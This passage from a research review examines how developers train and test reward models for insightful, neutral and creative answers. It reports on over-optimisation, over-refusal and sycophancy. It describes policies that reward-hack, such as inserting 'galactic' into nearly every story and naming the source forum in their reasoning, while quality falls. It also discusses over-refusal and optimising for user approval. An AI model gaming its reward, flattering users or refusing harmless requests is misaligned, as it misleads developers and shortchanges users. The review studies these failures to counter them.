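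But Lambert's argument is mainly about refusals, and it doesn't explain why answers lack distinctive content. Pooled comparisons and typicality bias affect answers whether or not anyone asks for caution. A developer could eliminate every needless refusal and still have a policy that lists the same five causes for every failed reform. Lambert also includes hedging, excessive apologies and over-refusal among the signs of over-optimisation. Part of the critics' case therefore still stands even on refusals, because developers may ask for moderate caution and get much more after training too hard on an imperfect score.

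Developers could distinguish between these explanations by training several policies from the same reference model, with the same algorithm and quality comparisons, and changing only the safety data. They would count refusals of harmless questions, and specialists would count insights in the answers. If less cautious safety data reduced refusals but left insights just as rare, Lambert would be right about refusals, but the critics' objection to the content would still stand.

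Developers also choose to give everyone much the same model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. Some readers want a model that challenges them, while others find that irritating. A default that neither group minds may make commercial sense, but it is a poor source of labels for insight.

### What developers want on contested topics

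Developers are most open about intending their models to be neutral. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's guidelines around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem likely to welcome it.

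*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also warns against optimising for immediate approval. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or consequences they had overlooked, while leaving the decision to them. That describes a useful but unwelcome answer quite well. However, the update may have made interesting answers less of a priority, since OpenAI removed its section on being curious, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz regrets the removal and also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

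Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions. It also wants Claude to avoid being deliberately vague, so it treats neutrality as different from saying nothing.

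These guidelines leave more room for unpopular answers than their emphasis on balance might suggest. It depends on what kind of claim the answer makes:

| Unpopular answer | Room under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The reform failed because of its most popular feature | Yes, if the evidence supports it, because an objective answer can reach an unwelcome conclusion |
| Here is the strongest case for abolishing the reform, as you requested | Yes, because the user asked for one side |
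| The reform was unjust, and no government should try it again | Usually not, unless the user asked for that perspective |

The first row is the most important for insight, and the guidelines are hardest to apply there. People who disagree about a reform's value often disagree about what it caused. The model also has to decide which facts belong in an objective answer. When OpenAI published an earlier version of the Spec, TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive or disingenuous to suggest that "important context" could be kept apart from controversy. That objection is fair, but some selections of facts are still better than others. Specialists on both sides may agree that an explanation accounts for more of the evidence even if one side dislikes its implications.

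OpenAI also admits that training doesn't fully produce the behaviour described in its new Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always match its constitution. The guidelines are therefore evidence of what developers intend, and tests are needed to show what the models do.

### What tests of neutrality measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that measures five kinds of bias using about 500 prompts, written with different political slants, on 100 topics. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The most common faults were expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, and escalating a user's charged language. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported 30% less bias than in earlier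 models.

A test like this rightly penalises a model for volunteering its politics. But if the grader mistakes a conclusion from evidence for a personal opinion, it will also penalise an explanation that attributes the problem to the popular feature. A model trained against that grader would learn to list possible causes and never say which one the evidence favours. Developers can check for this by giving the grader answers with well-supported but unpopular conclusions, and others that present an opinion as a finding.

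Anthropic tests Claude for even-handedness, meaning that it treats opposing political positions alike. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on the company's own test. The site found no published figure for the number of prompt pairs behind that result, and ran its own test with 36 pairs of politically mirrored prompts. A judge model from another company rated the two Claude models in this test even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%, so the test can't confirm Anthropic's figure.

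Even a perfect score for even-handedness would be little evidence of quality. If one user asks for the best argument for a reform and another asks for the best argument against it, two equally dull answers would score as well as two equally brilliant ones. Developers who use even-handedness as a reward need a separate quality score for each answer. Otherwise, the policy can increase its reward by making its stronger answer worse.

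*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard that leaves more room for strong arguments. An answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on both. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with its conclusion. For example, an answer that 70% of each side considers fair would meet the equal-approval requirement, while one that 90% of supporters and 60% of opponents consider fair would not, although its average approval is higher.

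This could work as a limit, with quality judged separately. Alone, it would measure quality poorly, because the answer that the most people find fair may simply be the most complete summary of what both sides already believe. Developers would also have to identify the sides, which is easy in a two-party election but harder when economists and historians disagree about a reform for several unrelated reasons.

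Most conversations do not need such a test. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app, and only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A reward that favours neutral-sounding answers everywhere would therefore apply a rule meant for roughly 1 conversation in 17 to the other 16, where a user may want to know which explanation of a strange experimental result is the most convincing.

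When a question divides people politically, developers can recruit raters from each side and ask them whether each answer treats their view fairly and how well it argues for its conclusion. An answer has to pass on fairness with both groups. After that, the reward should depend only on the quality of the argument, not on whether raters agree with the conclusion. Developers can test whether raters separate the two by showing them equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions. If both sides consistently give lower scores to the argument against their own position, their political views are still affecting their quality scores.

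## Choosing a kind of reward model and testing it on outputs that are hard to judge

Developers who have comparisons they trust can use them to train a scalar reward model or a generative one, or they can skip training and prompt a judge model. Results for all three vary widely across tests on creative writing. In one test, scalar models do barely better than chance, and in another, a scalar model ties for first place.

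### How each kind reaches a verdict, and what it costs

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) compared all three kinds on short stories. The scalar model scores each story separately, and the story with the higher score wins. The generative model reads both stories and answers with a single letter, A or B. A second version of it writes out its reasoning first. The untrained judge models also read both stories and are prompted to give an explanation before the verdict.

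Comparing answers in pairs takes more computation as the number of answers grows. To rank eight answers, a scalar model runs eight times. A pairwise model runs 28 times to compare every pair, or 56 times if the developers show it each pair in both orders. With 64 answers, the scalar model runs 64 times and the pairwise model runs 4,032 times, counting both orders. Any written reasoning adds computation to each run.

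A trained model also needs labels. Fein and colleagues used Reddit votes to label 43,827 pairs. Training took between three hours and a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, so the computing was cheap. The same number of labels would have cost about $329,000 at the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their specialists. A judge model needs no training labels, but developers still need some labels to test its judgments.

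Each kind of reward model also has its own flaws. A scalar model gives no reasons, so developers can only guess why an answer scored well. A model that compares pairs can favour whichever answer comes first, and its verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The wording of the question also matters. In a pilot for *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a basic check of the judges' competence worked when the question asked for the "better" story but failed when it asked for the more "creative" one. Developers who want verdicts on insight should test the exact question they plan to use.

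### How much accuracy depends on length and errors

A reward model can seem accurate just by favouring longer text. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, always picking the longer story would have matched the votes in 65% of pairs. They discarded pairs until the longer story won only half the time. They also trained small models on much larger, less carefully filtered sets. With one set of 395,000 pairs, which didn't account for when the stories were posted, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With another of 1.03 million pairs, which wasn't balanced for length, accuracy stopped at 70% and the model strongly preferred longer stories. The 43,827 cleaned pairs gave better results than either.

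*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test designed to control for errors as well as length. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by 20 language models, in genres from poetry to advertising. An automatic screen discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if the scores differed by at least one point, two of three annotators agreed on the winner, and the lengths weren't too different.

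On average, four scalar models picked the winner 52.7% of the time and 14 judge models 53.9%. The best generative model reached 81.8%, and the paper concludes that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. Its detailed results don't support that conclusion:

| Model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
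| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best judge in English | Judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |

The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The paper averages the scalar models' scores across both languages, and the same average for the three generative models is 64.6%. Without the best generative model, it falls to 58.1%, slightly below the best scalar model's 59.1%. The paper also found almost no correlation between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a judge, scored 48.1% in English. The other two generative models also reason before they answer, so reasoning can't fully explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored higher.

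The scalar average is also unreliable. It includes AceMath, which was built for mathematics and whose English scores match Skywork-Gemma's exactly in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Such a close match is very unlikely for two unrelated models and suggests a copying error. Leaving out AceMath and Skywork-Gemma's English score raises the scalar average to 54.9%, which is still poor, though RM-Mistral's 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far too high to be luck.

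The paper also emphasizes large swings in accuracy between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Almost all of the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so there were probably only about 11 poetry pairs, although the paper reports at least 20 per category. If so, AceMath got two of 11 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 5% to 48%. Skywork-Gemma's 81.8% on the same poems is compatible with 52% to 95%.

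The matching also did not fully work. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long texts inflate the first figure, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792. The scoring guide gives a 1 to texts with awkward word choice, a rigid template or even the wrong language, and the typical rejected Chinese text scored 1. Some easy cues therefore remained, which makes the best model's 81.8% less impressive and the scalar models' low scores worse.

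### Training data matters more than the kind of model

On the 2,480 test pairs in LitBench, the best scalar and generative models both reached 78% accuracy after training on Reddit votes, so the choice between the two types made almost no difference. The best judge without that training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and the test is large enough for the five-point lead to be real. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 58% as an untrained judge. Training added 20 points, since one of the two best models was a scalar model built on a Llama of the same size.

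*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a test that looks harder. StoryRMB has 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. Of the eight existing scalar models, four scored between 31% and 50%, and four did worse than guessing. Training on about 100,000 pairs raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%.

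These percentages look lower than LitBench's only because there are more ways to be wrong. An extension of the Bradley-Terry formula makes them roughly comparable. If the preferred story leads three equally good rivals by g points, it comes first with probability

P = e^g / (e^g + 3)

A 66.3% chance of coming first among four corresponds to winning about 86% of pairs, and a 75.0% chance corresponds to 90%. By that pairwise measure, StoryRMB is easier than LitBench.

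Xia and colleagues' training pairs need a closer look, because few of them record readers' choices:

| How the pair was made | Pairs | Why one story counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Two human stories of the same type | About 6,000 | More people had read or liked it |
| A human story and a model's altered version | About 30,000 | A person wrote it |
| Two continuations by models | About 10,000 | Its model had seen the human continuation |
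| Two stories by a model | The remaining 54,000 or so | Another model preferred it |

The researchers checked the assumptions behind the second and third rows on only 20 samples each. The method in the last row mostly trains one model to reproduce another's preferences. That may help on StoryRMB in particular, because four language models chose most of its preferred stories and people then checked the choices.

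Both trained models also had an advantage because their training data came from sources much like those used for the test. This is partly what developers want, since comparisons of the outputs they care about are more useful to them than a general reward model that scores well elsewhere. But the advantage will be smaller on any other kind of text.

In LitBench, written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained their generative model on explanations by GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues saw a similar drop when their model explained its predictions of research success, as did Mule and colleagues. Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge also reasons, but training improved it greatly. This may be because its training rewarded correct verdicts without constraining the reasoning, while the LitBench model had to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations. None of these experiments isolates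 that cause.

When the untrained judges in LitBench discussed the plot in their explanations, their verdicts were about 15 points more accurate. Most other features of the explanations made little difference. Reasoning may help more with open questions than with stories, because a reader can enjoy a story without working anything out but may need several steps to check whether an explanation of the failed reform fits the facts. Developers can test this by training versions with and without reasoning on the same labels.

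### Judges that prefer model-written text

Xia and colleagues separately tested prompts where a person wrote the preferred story and models wrote the rejected ones. Existing reward models and judges did much worse on these than on prompts where models wrote every story. Their own model did better, but it was trained on about 30,000 pairs in which the human story was always preferred. It may have learned to recognise human authorship, a problem that also arises when developers take all their good examples from specialists.

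More capable judges show the same preference. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred model-written sections of research papers to sections by human experts in 63.5–84.6% of cases. Rubrics tuned on human writing reversed the result. The judges may sometimes be right, since a model's section may be clearer than an expert's, but their verdicts depend heavily on what developers ask them to look for. If developers pair specialists' answers with the policy's and let a judge label the pairs without guidance, it could mark many of the specialists' insightful answers as worse.

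*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a judge model's verdicts with a human reviewer's on only 30 pairs of texts. The two agreed on 63% of pairs about which text followed its instructions better, but on only 40% about which was better written. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement was not necessarily 50%, but the weighted κ for quality, which corrects for chance, was just 0.08. When the researchers swapped the order of the texts, the judge gave the same verdict on quality 83% of the time, so its verdicts were stable but had little to do with the reviewers'. Only one person judged each pair, and a second person might have disagreed with the first as often as the model did.

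Judges did better on research proposals. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on which of two proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases, and a judge trained to predict citations agreed with them on likely impact in 46 of 60. These counts exclude ties, the hardest cases. The sample is also small, so 43 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate from 59% to 81%.

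*MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study of chatbot answers in which people agreed with each other about 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. In *MindTailor*'s comparisons of emotional support, three judge models agreed with each other 82–91% of the time excluding ties. The tasks differ, but judge models can be at least as unanimous as people, so a unanimous panel of models is weak evidence that people would agree.

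### Answers that divide raters

A test with two or three raters per item can't show much about disputed answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as to write a motto or a metaphor. They compared the average ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models and from two judge models using two rubrics each.

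The match was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. Scores based only on how predictable each answer was to a language model did slightly better, at 0.36. Individual reward models varied widely. One with 70 billion parameters scored 0.08 and another with 8 billion scored 0.46, so developers can't rely on size or a high place on a general ranking to pick a model.

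Jiang and colleagues also report that the match gets worse where raters disagree. This depends on how they measured disagreement:

| Answers compared | Reward models | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The 30 with ratings spread most evenly over the scale | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| The 30 with the most raters outside the commonest rating | 0.38 | 0.19 |

With only 30 answers, a correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3. A drop in the second row also has a simpler explanation. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average about 3, so the most disputed answers have nearly the same average, which leaves little difference for an imperfect model to detect. There is fairly good evidence that reward models match people poorly on open-ended requests, but only weak evidence that they fail completely on disputed answers.

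A similar problem affects the paper's claim about answers of similar quality. When the researchers kept the 80% of answers with the most similar ratings across all requests, the figure for reward models fell from 0.33 to 0.18 under one method. When they selected similar answers within each request, the figure under the same method was 0.32. Training compares answers to the same request, so 0.32 is the more relevant figure.

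The paper is better known for arguing that different language models give much the same answers. In its main example, 25 models' metaphors for time form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. They found rivers in 80.5% of answers and many less common images in the rest, with no second large group. They also showed that 20–32% of answers with different ideas count as convergent under the original paper's similarity threshold because they respond to the same prompt. They leave open whether models are too alike, and their criticisms don't concern the reward models.

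### Why the scores differ

The three writing tests differ in almost everything that could affect a score:

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench | StoryRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | Models | People | Mostly models |
| Who chose the winners | Trained annotators | Reddit voters | Four models, then people |
| Main cues removed | Errors, and length in part | Length, and longer exposure to voters | None directly |
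| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Untrained judges | 42–69% | 58–73% | 24–66% |
| General scalar models | 47–63% | Not tested | 15–50% |
| Best model trained for the test | None | 78% | 75% |

The source of the labels matters most. A Reddit score adds up many readers' votes, so it is less noisy than one person's choice, but it also reflects popularity and timing. Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the winner was posted later, which removes the advantage of longer exposure but not the advantage of posting at a busy hour. StoryRMB's labels began with models' votes, which gives judge models an advantage they wouldn't have if readers had chosen the winners.

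LitBench also shows how much a score can fall when both the texts and the raters change. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, in sets of 64, and used their scalar model to pick the best and worst story in each set. Crowd workers preferred the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 73% on Reddit stories, did no better than chance on the new ones.

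The 57% can't be interpreted without knowing how often LitBench's crowd workers agreed with each other. It seems very low, because the best and worst of 64 should be easy to tell apart, but individual readers may not agree on which is better. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment agreed so little that a perfect reward model would match any one of them only 54–64% of the time. The scalar model was close to the limit if LitBench's crowd workers were as divided as those readers, but far from it if they mostly agreed.

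For most developers, a scalar model trained on their own comparisons is the sensible default. It matched the generative model in LitBench, and it needs far less compute when a policy produces millions of answers. A judge model suits requirements that developers can write down, and it can do a first screen before any labels exist. A generative model is worth the extra compute if a pilot shows that reading answers together, or reasoning about them, improves accuracy on the quality in question.

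### A test plan

The test pairs should be the policy's own answers to questions that aren't in the training data. Specialists first check both answers for errors, and the developers keep pairs in which both are sound and the lengths are within, say, 10% of each other. The developers then test a few crude rules, such as always picking the longer answer or the one with more headings. If any rule scores well above 50%, the matching has failed to remove a cue. An unmatched set is also useful, because insightful answers may need more words and a matched test would leave some of them out.

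A reward model that reads two answers together should be tested on every pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first answer scores 50% if developers average the two orders, the same as random guessing. It scores zero if a verdict counts only when it is right in both orders. Reporting both figures distinguishes a model that guesses at random from one that strongly favors a position. Scalar models don't need this check because they score each answer separately.

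Accuracy should be reported for each genre or type of question, with the number of pairs and an interval. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy, 25 pairs give a margin of error of 18 points, 100 pairs give 9, and 400 give 4.5, though the formula is unreliable for very small samples. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tests its story reward model on 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. That is enough for a margin of about 4 points overall, but not for fine comparisons between eight genres. If several pairs share a question, the true margin is wider because the pairs aren't independent.

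Next, the developers need to know what score is possible. They can have five specialists judge each pair, hide one specialist's choice, and compare how often the reward model and the majority of the other four predict it. They count a tie among the four as half a correct prediction and repeat the process for each specialist. If the majority is right 72% of the time and the reward model 70%, improving the model would help little. If the reward model is right only 58% of the time, the specialists share a preference that it hasn't learned.

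A reward model needs a separate test on the best outputs, because its average accuracy over random pairs will hide failures on them. If insights are as rare as in the running example, the model could prefer the ordinary answer to the insightful one every time and lose only 2 points of accuracy.

Xia and colleagues came closer to a suitable test. People ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and the researchers checked which reward model picked the higher-ranked story. Against each of five general scalar models, their best model picked the higher-ranked story 68–75% of the time and the lower-ranked one 14–26% of the time, and they tied otherwise. The researchers didn't compare it with GPT-4o in this test, so the result only shows that it beats weak models.

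To test a reward model for insight, the developers could collect 16 of the policy's answers to each of 200 questions: one that specialists consider insightful, one that sounds insightful but is false, and 14 ordinary ones. They would then count how often the reward model ranks the insightful answer first and how often it ranks the false one first. Random guessing would put each first about 6% of the time. Suppose one reward model ranks the insightful answer first for 40% of the questions and the false one first for 35%, while another does so for 30% and 5%. The first model finds more insightful answers, but nearly half of the insightful-sounding answers it ranks first are false, so the second is probably better for training the policy. Even these counts only loosely predict what a policy will learn.

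## Training on the reward and checking the result

A reward model can pass every test beforehand and still fail when a policy is trained on it, because training keeps changing the policy's outputs in whatever way raises the score. Over-optimisation begins when those changes start to reduce real quality.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided paying people to judge every output by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a policy against each smaller model and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

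Two formulas fit the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. As d increases, the gain peaks and then falls, reaching zero at twice the peak distance with best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. But a run that goes only 50% past the peak distance keeps 75% of the peak gain with best-of-n and 89% with reinforcement learning.

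Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so developers can't use their results to calculate how much training a set of 5,000 specialist ratings would support.

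Random mistakes in the reward model don't easily explain the fall in quality. If the mistakes are unrelated to quality and vary as much as quality does, about half of any gain in score is real, so quality still rises. A fall suggests faults that the policy can learn to exploit. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

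### Stock phrases and surface marks of depth

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a story-writing policy against LitBench's scalar reward model. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model never scored the policy's written reasoning, but the share of it that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

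A rater who saw only one story containing "galactic" would have no reason to mark it down. A policy trained to be insightful could also develop habits that look fine in a single answer. Suppose the reward model has learned, correctly, that the best answer about one reform blamed the reform's most popular feature. The policy may then blame the most popular feature of every reform. It may also open with a paradox or announce what everyone else has missed. Developers will notice these habits more easily if they read 50 answers to different questions in one sitting.

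Baldo and colleagues' remedy adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 outputs with their scores and looks for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller judge model then checks every new output against the current list of habits, and each match costs half a point:

r = reward model's score − 0.5 · number of listed habits

With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. In an experiment on counselling, the researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the answer with a listed habit lost. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed, and the policy over-optimised the new reward model too, mostly through different habits.

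Judge models gave the benchmark scores, so the scores don't show that readers would notice the improvement. In the counselling experiment, the model that wrote the penalties was also the main judge, although a second judge model found a similar benefit. Written penalties can only catch faults that a model can describe, and a repeated phrase is much easier to describe than an insight.

### More accurate reward models that trained weaker writers

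Developers would normally choose the reward model with the highest accuracy on test pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, examined whether that choice also produces the best policy. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
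2. The gold model labelled about 21,800 pairs, which they used to train smaller generative reward models. Some answered A or B directly, and others reasoned first.
3. Policies of various sizes wrote two stories per prompt. A reward model compared the stories in both orders, and the policy trained on its choices with DPO.
4. Every ten steps they saved some of the policy's stories, and the gold model compared stories from different points in training.

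They converted the gold model's choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. The chance that it prefers a story from policy A to one from policy B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. As with reward scores, only the differences mean anything, and only within one set of comparisons.

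Reward models that reasoned before judging were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but training against them usually produced worse policies. When the policy and the reward model each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with a reward model that answered directly peaked at 961 Elo, while the one trained with a reasoning reward model peaked at 803. With that gap, the gold model would prefer the first policy's stories about 71% of the time.

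The policy trained with reasoning then got worse. Its gold rating peaked at step 320 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The gold model would choose the step-320 version over the step-460 version about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, the policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The size of the fall is uncertain because the gold rating had been 577 only ten steps before the end.

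The table shows all eight matched settings. These ratings come from a different set of comparisons, so they can't be combined with the figures above.

| Policy's parameters | Reward model's parameters | Lead of direct answers at the peak, in Elo (95% interval) | Chance that the gold model prefers the policy trained with direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
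| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

Direct answers won in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the gold model's comparisons. Each setting had one training run per method, and a repeat might have given a different result.

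The evidence is too weak to conclude that reasoning makes a reward model worse to train on. The gold model also answers directly and belongs to the same family as the others, so it may make the same errors as the direct models. The training methods differed too, since the direct models learned to imitate the gold labels and the reasoning models were trained with GRPO. No human readers evaluated the outputs. A different judge model compared the best outputs from two of the settings and preferred those from the direct-answer setting in only 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with no difference.

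The evidence against choosing a reward model by its test accuracy is stronger because the same problem appears among the reasoning models alone. One version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn reasoning that works on human stories but becomes unreliable as the policy's stories change, though they didn't test this. Developers can guard against a poor choice by doing a short training run with each of two or three promising reward models and asking specialists to compare the resulting policies.

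A high rating also doesn't show that the stories are varied. In the setting with 4 billion parameters on both sides, 94% of the stories from the best point in the direct-answer run began with the same line. The gold model received two stories at a time, so it could not penalise this repetition across the set.

### Where training loses variety

A model may lose much of its variety before anyone trains it on ratings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through three training paths. At each stage, the researchers had the model write 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

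| Training path | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples from two models | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Examples from many sources | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

On the first path, imitation had already removed most of the variety, which left little for DPO to remove. The reinforcement learning mostly used rewards that a program can check, so its small effect here doesn't show that training on a reward model for taste would be equally harmless.

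Sixteen stories from the base model had as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones. Either of the first two paths reduced that figure to about 2.6, but a judge model preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred the resulting stories to the base model's only about half the time. The trained models also used more varied wording even though their stories were more similar in content, so counting distinct words would not have detected the loss of variety.

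More capable models also lose variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before instruction training, but less varied stories after it. Training on more examples reduced variety further. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite included a lighthouse in half of the 20,000 stories it wrote in response to "write a story".

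Springer and colleagues' remedy is to put a short description of the topic and contents before each document in pretraining, so the model learns to write a wide range of descriptions. Later training teaches it to answer from a description but doesn't change how it chooses descriptions. In the best case, this avoided about five-sixths of the usual loss, but few developers can use the method because it requires training a model from scratch.

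### A stronger penalty, early stopping and fresh ratings

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it only keeps the policy close to the reference model. If half of the reference model's stories contain a lighthouse, a strong penalty will keep that proportion near half. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

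A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak gold rating rose from about 360 to 1,120. With β at 0.1, the KL divergence had reached only about 0.06, so the policy had barely changed. These runs ended at step 260, and the gold rating under the weaker penalty might have declined later.

Early stopping keeps the policy from before the decline, but developers need a measure other than the reward to tell when the decline begins. They can't reuse the number of steps from a pilot with a smaller policy, because larger policies can peak much earlier. With reasoning reward models of the same size, Raychev and colleagues' smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Developers should save several versions during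 training and have specialists compare them. They should then test the winner on new questions, because the version that comes out best will have done so partly by luck.

Fresh ratings of the current policy's outputs can correct faults that appeared after the first ratings. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Baldo and colleagues' failed repair would be stronger evidence against this approach if their new pairs had come from new human judgements instead of a model's list of habits.

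### Rewarding variety directly

Developers can also add variety to the training objective. *PRISM* (2026) lists several versions, including rewards for rare outcomes, rewards for differences in wording or meaning, and bonuses for outputs that the policy has rarely tried. Others replace the usual KL penalty with a penalty for no longer producing outputs that the reference model would produce.

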